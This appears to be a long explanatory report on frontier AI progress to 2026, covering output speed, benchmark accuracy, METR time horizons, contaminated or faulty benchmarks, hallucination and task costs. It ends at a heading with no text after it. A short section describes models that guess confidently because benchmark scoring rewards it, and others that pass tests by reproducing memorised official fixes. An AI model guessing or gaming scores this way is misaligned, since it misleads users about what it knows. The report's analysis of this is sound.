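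No leading model is known to use diffusion for its answers, but the technique is already useful for drafting. Xiaomi's fast version of MiMo uses a method called DFlash, in which a small model fills in a whole block of draft tokens in a single pass. The main model still checks every token, so a poor draft wastes time but does not affect the answer.

### Chips with large on-chip memory

Another option is to keep the parameters in fast memory on the chip. Groq's chips can read memory at up to 80 TB per second, 24 times as fast as an H100, but each holds only about 230 MB, so a 70 GB model would need more than 300 of them. In 2024, the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips was only two to three times slower than Groq. This fits Erdil's cube-root rule, since the cube root of 24 is about 2.9.

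Cerebras makes a chip 57 times as large as an H100, with 44 GB of memory on it, so each model needs fewer chips and fewer exchanges between them. Willison reports that Cerebras served Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens per second in August 2024 and at 2,000 in October. The chip was presumably the same, so the improvement must have come from software.

OpenAI released its first model for Cerebras chips, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on 12 February 2026. It wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second at first and more than 1,200 about a week later. However, Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that accepts only text and has a context window of 128,000 tokens. It scored 58.4% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 77.3% for the full model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. OpenAI says ordinary AI chips still produce tokens most cheaply for general use.

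Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a single model into the circuits of its chip, so a customer who wants a newer model needs a new chip. Its version of Llama 3.1 8B writes 17,000 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer takes less than 0.02 seconds. The parameters have only 3 or 6 bits each. The model was already a year and a half old when the chip appeared in February 2026.

Xiaomi reached a similar speed to Spark without special chips. Its MiMo-V2.5-Pro model has about a trillion parameters. From 9 to 23 June 2026, Xiaomi offered a version that wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight ordinary AI chips. The fast version combined 4-bit experts, DFlash drafting and software that Xiaomi developed with TileRT for this model. It was about ten times as fast as the standard version and cost three times as much. Customers had to apply for access, and Xiaomi warned that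 it had few machines available.

### Whether leading models have become faster

The table lists speeds for one user and the conditions under which each applies. The GPT-4 figure comes from *Trends Across the AI Frontier* (Hill-Smith and Cameron, 2025), a talk by the founders of Artificial Analysis. The September 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*.

| Date | Model | Tokens per second | Conditions |
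|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | about 40 | standard service, from memory |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 2,000 | Cerebras chips |
| May 2025 | Gemini Diffusion | 857 | preview of a small diffusion model |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | smaller model, Cerebras chips |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | model built into a Taalas chip |
| June 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | over 1,000 | two-week trial at three times the price |
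| July 2026 | Mercury 2 | 939 | diffusion model |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 54 | standard service, highest effort |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 52 | standard service, highest effort |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | standard service, highest effort, initial wait included |

The standard versions of leading models gained little speed between 2023 and September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was about a third faster than GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote roughly 73 tokens per second in October 2025. This estimate comes from the coding company Windsurf's statement that its own model reached 950 tokens per second and was 13 times as fast. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 62 tokens per second for a model that Anthropic released in September 2026.

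Fable 5.2 appears to be a real improvement in speed, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Artificial Analysis changed its method in the same month. The new tests count the initial wait, use each provider's own token counts, and include agents' work over several turns. These changes may explain part of the gap between 62 and 103 tokens per second.

Speed at a fixed level of ability has risen much more. Hill-Smith and Cameron reported that by mid-2025 users could get answers comparable to GPT-4's at more than 300 tokens per second, over seven times the original speed. They attribute this to mixture-of-experts designs, better small models, improved software and newer chips. Developers of leading models have apparently used most of the same advances to run more capable models at about the old speed. By the square-root rule, a model four times as large needs twice the efficiency to run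 at the same speed. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gain went into size.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon highest for speed and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 highest for intelligence, so the fastest models were again not the most capable.

Customers can pay for speed without switching to a smaller model. In February 2026, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.5 times as fast as the standard version and cost six times as much, or $150 per million output tokens. Within a year, Anthropic offered the same speed-up for Claude Fable 5.2 at twice the standard price.

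How much customers value speed is unclear. To match the prices and speeds that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with about the cube of its speed, so that a customer would pay eight times as much for a token at twice the speed. This figure also assumes that providers choose the speed their customers want most, which may not have been true in a young market with limited capacity. But Alderson has met nobody who uses the fast modes for everyday work, and attributes this to their price.

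No reliable long-run series exists for the speed of leading models. Artificial Analysis switched its standard test from inputs of 1,000 tokens to 10,000 in March 2026, and to an average over several kinds of work in November. Its *AI Trends* charts output speed over time for models above fixed levels of ability, not for the leading model of each period. Providers also change chips, software and batch sizes after release, so testing an old model now does not show how fast it was at release. Nobody can retest a model once a company has withdrawn it.

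## How accuracy rose and how it is measured

Developers of leading models have put most of their efficiency gains into getting more tasks right. To compare the methods they used, it helps to have one scale for many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

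expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

### More training computation and data

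Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained all its 2023 Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion parameters took ten times as much computation as the one with 7 billion. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the smaller model has an ECI of 98 and the larger one has an ECI of 114.

Training a model on more text can make up for having fewer parameters. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, is about a ninth of the size of Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, so training the two models took similar amounts of computation. Llama 3 8B has an ECI of 116. Meta had also improved the quality of its data, which may explain part of this result. DeepMind ran a cleaner experiment in 2022, when it trained Chinchilla with the same computation as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of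 the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly, compared with 60% for Gopher.

### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training software makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek's method compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

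adjustment = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct, and each correct one earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct solutions get an adjustment of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the adjustments are zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

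DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is good evidence that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy, because DeepSeek applied it to an existing base model without first training the model on worked examples. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek hadn't given it long solutions to learn from.

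Reinforcement learning depends on a reliable way to check results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in programming and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

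### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and tools

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it has to produce the next one. If it writes down an intermediate result, later tokens can draw on that result, and the calculation can continue for as long as the token limit allows. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. Their ECI scores are 145 and 139. (The two also differ in the last phase of their training, so reasoning may not account for all six points.)

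A model can also use more computation on a problem by attempting it several times. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Software then has to pick out the correct attempt. For code, it can run tests. For other problems, it can take the most common answer or have a second model rate the attempts.

OpenAI's figures for its first reasoning model, o1, show how much reasoning and selection each added on the 2024 AIME:

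- GPT-4o, without reasoning: 12%
- o1, one attempt: 74%
- o1, most common of 64 answers: 83%
- o1, best of 1,000 answers according to a scoring model: 93%

Few users would pay for 1,000 attempts. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each answer, and these score 0.3 to 3 ECI points higher than the standard versions. The gap has widened with each generation in Epoch's data, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

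Models can use tools for work they do unreliably on their own, such as recalling obscure facts or multiplying large numbers. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the total gain came from each of these methods, partly because the methods depend on one another. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scores nearly 7 ECI points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, but R1 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, so the effects of the training and the longer reasoning are hard to separate.

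### The pace since 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had the highest score at release and another to the 10 earlier record-holders without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for models without reasoning rises by 6. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain that takes about 17 months at 14 points a year and more than three years at 6.

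Reasoning, together with the reinforcement learning behind it, is the most likely main cause of the acceleration. The timing and the gap between the two Qwen models both support this. But reasoning may not account for all of it, because spending on training also rose. Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so nobody knows how much models without reasoning would have improved.

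The record rose unevenly. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch's data had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend line was at about 165. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, close to the trend line. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

Lee's analysis also breaks the score down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reversed the overall order, placing GPT-6 Astra 5 points below Fable 5.1 on its own index and level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of tests can therefore decide which of the top few models ranks first, but the 40-point ECI difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra is much too large to depend on that choice.

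### Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by about a thousand specialists. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the test, kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed. This is partly why the best model scored only 8% when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. It had tools, unlike the models in the 2025 paper, but tools added only about 8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the rise therefore has other causes, unless tools help Fable 5.2 far more.

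ARC-AGI-3 relies much less on knowledge. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a model has to try actions to discover how each game works and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game, and leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

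### Time horizons

Most benchmark scores are percentages with no obvious practical meaning. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. First, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

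probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. A model with a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.6 should succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, where the curve passes through 80%, is about 48 minutes.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

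A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always solve some of them and never solve others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore improve its results on only about a third of these tasks.

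The table gives horizons in human working time. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the value for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
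| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widened because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. As models approached the top of the suite, choices in the analysis also affected the results more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Since May, METR has labelled all values above 16 hours as unreliable.

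On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from an updated suite with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, more than 600 times GPT-4's horizon. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are also estimates.

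The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But if METR's timings were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, all horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

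The choice of tasks affects even the estimated growth rate. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for GPT-5 went up.

The same multiple of the time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. In the refitted data, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the early part of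 METR's chart exaggerates how much they improved.

Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal for long tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without it and found a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. This test used different tasks, which the model had nearly saturated, so dividing 40 hours by 40 minutes would not reliably measure how much reasoning adds.

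METR's chart covers work that a program can grade. In November, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since METR has only a few tasks of this kind, it cannot yet say how fast models are improving at them.

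In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at 1/33 of the horizon extrapolated from benchmarks for the same model at OpenAI, and 1/41 at Google. Faisal reports that the real-world horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, which would imply benchmark estimates of roughly nine and six hours.

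Naam's title goes too far, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, and warns that models do worse on messier work. OpenAI also reported in November that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. "A working week" therefore does not describe ordinary office work.

### Memorised questions and faulty answer keys

Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a benchmark's questions and answers can end up in the training data. In 2024, Scale AI measured the effect by writing about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular school arithmetic benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little.

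SWE-bench Verified had more serious problems. Each of its 500 tasks is to fix a bug reported in a real software project, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a specific name that was not in the bug report. It also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce details of some official fixes from memory. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

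These figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks have faulty tests. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so a model with a higher score must have passed some faulty tests, either by luck or by reproducing the official fix from its training data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 82% and 89% in Belcak and colleagues' experiments. Differences between models' scores in this range are a poor measure of their programming skill.

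Errors in an answer key can also make models look worse than they are. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose after the audit but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts, reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 338 problems remain, 43 of them in Tier 4, the hardest group.

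Humanity's Last Exam has the same weakness. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them.

FrontierMath also involves a conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. A high score for an OpenAI model is therefore weaker evidence than the same score for a rival's model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which would mean it missed one problem. Better evidence of the model's ability is OpenAI's report that it has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, since those problems had no known solutions that could have leaked.

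### Different set-ups and saturated tests

A model's score depends on the model itself and on its tools, instructions and limits on tokens and attempts. In early 2025, OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%.

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 was even wider. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted a score of 99.9%, which ARC Prize had recorded with an adapter for the provider's models. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up. Both scores are genuine. The higher one is relevant to customers who can use the same adapter, but only the standard set-up allows a fair comparison between developers. On that set-up, Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Models scored under 1% on the test in March, and by November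 the best models scored more than two thirds, even on the standard set-up.

Saturation has become the most common problem. Once a model misses only one of 43 problems, the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement, and a single ambiguous question can decide which model ranks first. Developers then switch to harder tests, where scores start low again. Epoch's ECI can put old and new tests on one scale if enough models have taken both, but it still needs some benchmarks that the best models fail, just as METR needed longer tasks.

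### Why models state falsehoods

A model can do well on difficult exams and still invent the date of a local election. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traced such errors to both phases of training. In the main phase, a model learns to continue text plausibly. This teaches it facts that follow a pattern or occur often. But someone's birthday follows no pattern, and if it occurs only once in the training data, the model is unlikely to retain it. The paper's mathematical argument implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the data occur exactly once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

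Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. For example, with a penalty of one point, the chance must be greater than 50%.

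Two benchmarks measure how well models recall facts without looking them up. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 short questions with a single correct answer, and its authors kept only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly. Google later reported 72% for Gemini 3 Pro on a corrected version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and takes account of guessing in two ways:

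- index = % correct − % wrong
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers that were not correct

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's small model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a newer small model from OpenAI, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but it would score much worse by the formulas of AA-Omniscience, with an index of −51 and a hallucination rate of 99%, compared with −4 and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

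Current models answer more questions correctly but still guess often. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly in November 2025, the best result at the time. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 88%, so it got about 41% of all the questions wrong. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the questions are deliberately obscure and the models cannot search the web.

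In a test closer to everyday use, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the US midterm elections. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. Such answers made up about one in ten from ChatGPT, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in three from Claude, although Anthropic's models were at or near the top of the general indexes that autumn.

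Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections. Voting rules differ between states and can change after a model's training ends, so a chatbot has to look them up on a current official page, and reasoning for longer does not help if it relies on an outdated page.

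## Time, tokens and price for a finished task

A chatbot that looks up voting rules on an official page gives a more reliable answer, but the search and the extra reading take time and money. All four gains involve trade-offs of this kind. Images and video fill the context window, long inputs slow down the output, and a model often has to write more tokens to be more accurate. Two formulas make these effects comparable:

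- time = waiting and reading time + tokens written ÷ output speed
- cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Intermediate reasoning counts as output when calculating both price and time. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It wrote 40 to 45 tokens per second in spot checks for Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). For the 16,000-token lease and a 300-token answer, the input costs 8 cents, the output costs less than 1 cent, and writing takes about 7 seconds. If the model first writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the total cost rises to 24 cents and writing takes almost two and a half minutes.

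### When a faster model takes longer

Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 2.5 times as fast as GPT-4 did in 2023, but at its highest effort setting it takes far longer to answer. Suppose that both write a 300-token answer and that GPT-4 starts after one second:

- GPT-4: 1 + 300 ÷ 40 = 8.5 seconds
- Claude Fable 5.2: 232 + 300 ÷ 103 = 235 seconds

The newer model takes 28 times as long as GPT-4 because it first writes about 24,000 tokens of reasoning. To finish as quickly, it would have to produce about 3,200 tokens per second, and no leading model comes close to that speed.

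The wait is worthwhile for a difficult proof but not for finding a date in a lease. Users can choose a lower effort setting, so 232 seconds is an upper figure for this model, not its usual response time.

### When speed pays for more attempts

A fast model can also make up for lower accuracy by trying again. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark solved 58.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the slower full model solved 77.3%. If an attempt takes 6,000 tokens, and Spark writes 1,000 tokens per second while the full model writes 60, Spark needs 6 seconds per attempt and the full model needs 100.

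Two attempts by Spark would take at most 12 seconds. They would probably solve fewer than 1 − 0.416² = 83% of the tasks, the share expected if attempts were independent, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, as METR found with GPT-5. If, for example, Spark always solved 39% of the tasks, never solved 22%, and solved the other 39% half the time, two attempts would solve 68%. Five attempts would take 30 seconds and solve 77%, about as many as one attempt by the full model. No number of attempts would raise the result above 78%.

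This works only if software can recognise a successful attempt. The extra attempts use more tokens, so the user saves time but not necessarily money. A provider could run five attempts by a slow model at the same time, but it would pay for all five. A fast model can make its attempts one after another and stop after the first success, which in this example takes 2.2 attempts on average.

### An agent that works from screenshots

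An agent reads and writes at every step and also waits for its tools. In OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. If each call involves 2 seconds of waiting and reading, 200 tokens of output at 103 tokens per second, and 1 second for the screen to change, the task would take 26 minutes, compared with 1.6 hours for a skilled person. Doubling the output speed would shorten it only to 21 minutes, because the agent spends most of its time waiting and reading.

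The cost grows faster than the number of steps, since the model needs its earlier screenshots again each time. In agents' work, nearly all of the input repeats earlier input, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*. If each screenshot takes 2,240 tokens and stays in the context, 318 screenshots come to only 0.7 million tokens, but the agent submits 114 million input tokens over the whole task. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, leaving out text and output, this costs:

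- $909 if the model processes all input afresh, at $8 per million tokens
- $28 if it processes each screenshot once and then reads it from the cache, at $0.20 per million

Compaction after every 20 screenshots would reduce the cost to about $7, but the agent would lose details of earlier screens.

Continuous recording fills the context window much sooner. Epoch AI assumes two images per second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens per second. At that rate, a million tokens cover about 33 minutes, and 10 million cover almost six hours. A 40-hour working week would need 72 million.

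Text-heavy screens may need more tokens per image. At 2,240 tokens per image, a million tokens would cover less than four minutes of a recording with two images per second. But an agent rarely needs images that often. If it takes one screenshot per action, a million tokens hold 446 screenshots of this size. At the pace of OSWorld 2.0, that is enough for work that takes a skilled person more than two hours.

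### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at a job over months, but a model's parameters stay fixed after training. The model can still learn from its earlier mistakes if a record of its past work is kept in the context window. From half an hour of recorded work, it could learn very little of what an experienced employee knows. Epoch AI calculates that 10 billion tokens would hold eight months of continuous screen recording, equivalent to 2.7 years of 40-hour weeks.

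Text takes up much less space. If a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, a record of both would take roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or about 36 million a year. A million-token window could hold about ten days of that record.

Written records leave out much of what people know from practice, such as the signs that a task is going wrong. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use idle time to work through and condense its record, or that developers could train a key-value cache to store experience more densely than text does.

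A model might not learn much even from a complete record. In LEAPS, most models could not use additional examples in long inputs. Models that ran a simulated vending-machine business sometimes lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Users also start new conversations because they find that models keep returning to earlier mistakes in long ones.

Cost is another obstacle. At Fable 5.2's cached price, keeping a year's text record of 36 million tokens in context would add $7.20 to every step, or nearly $2,300 to a task with 318 steps. Google DeepMind did not release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. For now, searchable files and notes are a more practical form of memory.

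### The price of a fixed level of performance

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from no change to a 900-fold drop per year, but they measure different things. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token among models that matched a given score on one of six benchmarks. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a whole benchmark. Roodman and Bye (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. Zhu (*The Price of Intelligence*, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices to build a quality-adjusted index, much as statistical agencies do for other goods.

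| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | tokens, without reasoning models | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | one run of a benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | a given benchmark score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Zhu | tokens, adjusted for quality | 2025 to 2026 | 2.1 times |
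| Zhu | a completed task | 2025 to 2026, where data allow | none |

The figure of 900 is extrapolated from seven months of prices for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. The lowest price for that level fell 63-fold, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, when Microsoft released its small model Phi 4. The line through only four prices implies a fall of about 900-fold over a full year. At the other extreme, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months, or about 9-fold a year.

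Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance becomes available. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Gundlach's team found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch's 2025 study covered several performance levels that had been available for less than a year, which helps explain its high median rate of decline.

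Measuring price per token instead of per finished task also changes the result. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Epoch left out reasoning models for this reason. It checked six of its trends, and in the one with the largest gap, the price per token fell 400-fold while the cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold. Token counts therefore explain only a small part of the difference between its 2025 results and the later ones.

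Studies of the cheapest suitable models also find larger price falls than studies of the whole market. Gundlach and colleagues found reductions nearly half as large when they included models that were worse value than earlier ones. This difference probably explains part of Zhu's much lower figure. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks that showed signs of leaked questions, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the estimated decline of 0.73.

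The best-supported estimate is that the price falls roughly tenfold a year for a buyer who needs a fixed benchmark score and switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. The 2026 estimate of 13-fold is within Gundlach's 90% interval for a mathematics benchmark (5.3 to 25.9) and slightly above the interval for GPQA Diamond (2.4 to 11.5). The interval for SWE-bench Verified is 0.7 to 32, so the data do not rule out a price increase.

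Individual examples can overstate how fast prices typically fall. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of decline they estimate, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

Better chips account for a small part of the decline. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so if prices fall 13-fold, chips leave almost a ninefold fall unexplained. Gundlach's team estimates that better models and software cut costs about threefold a year. To isolate this effect, they looked only at open models, whose providers have little room for high profit margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

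Prices can fall more than AI companies' costs do. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so customers may be paying less than the service costs. The estimates above are based on market prices, so they can't be used to test this objection.

### The price of the best model

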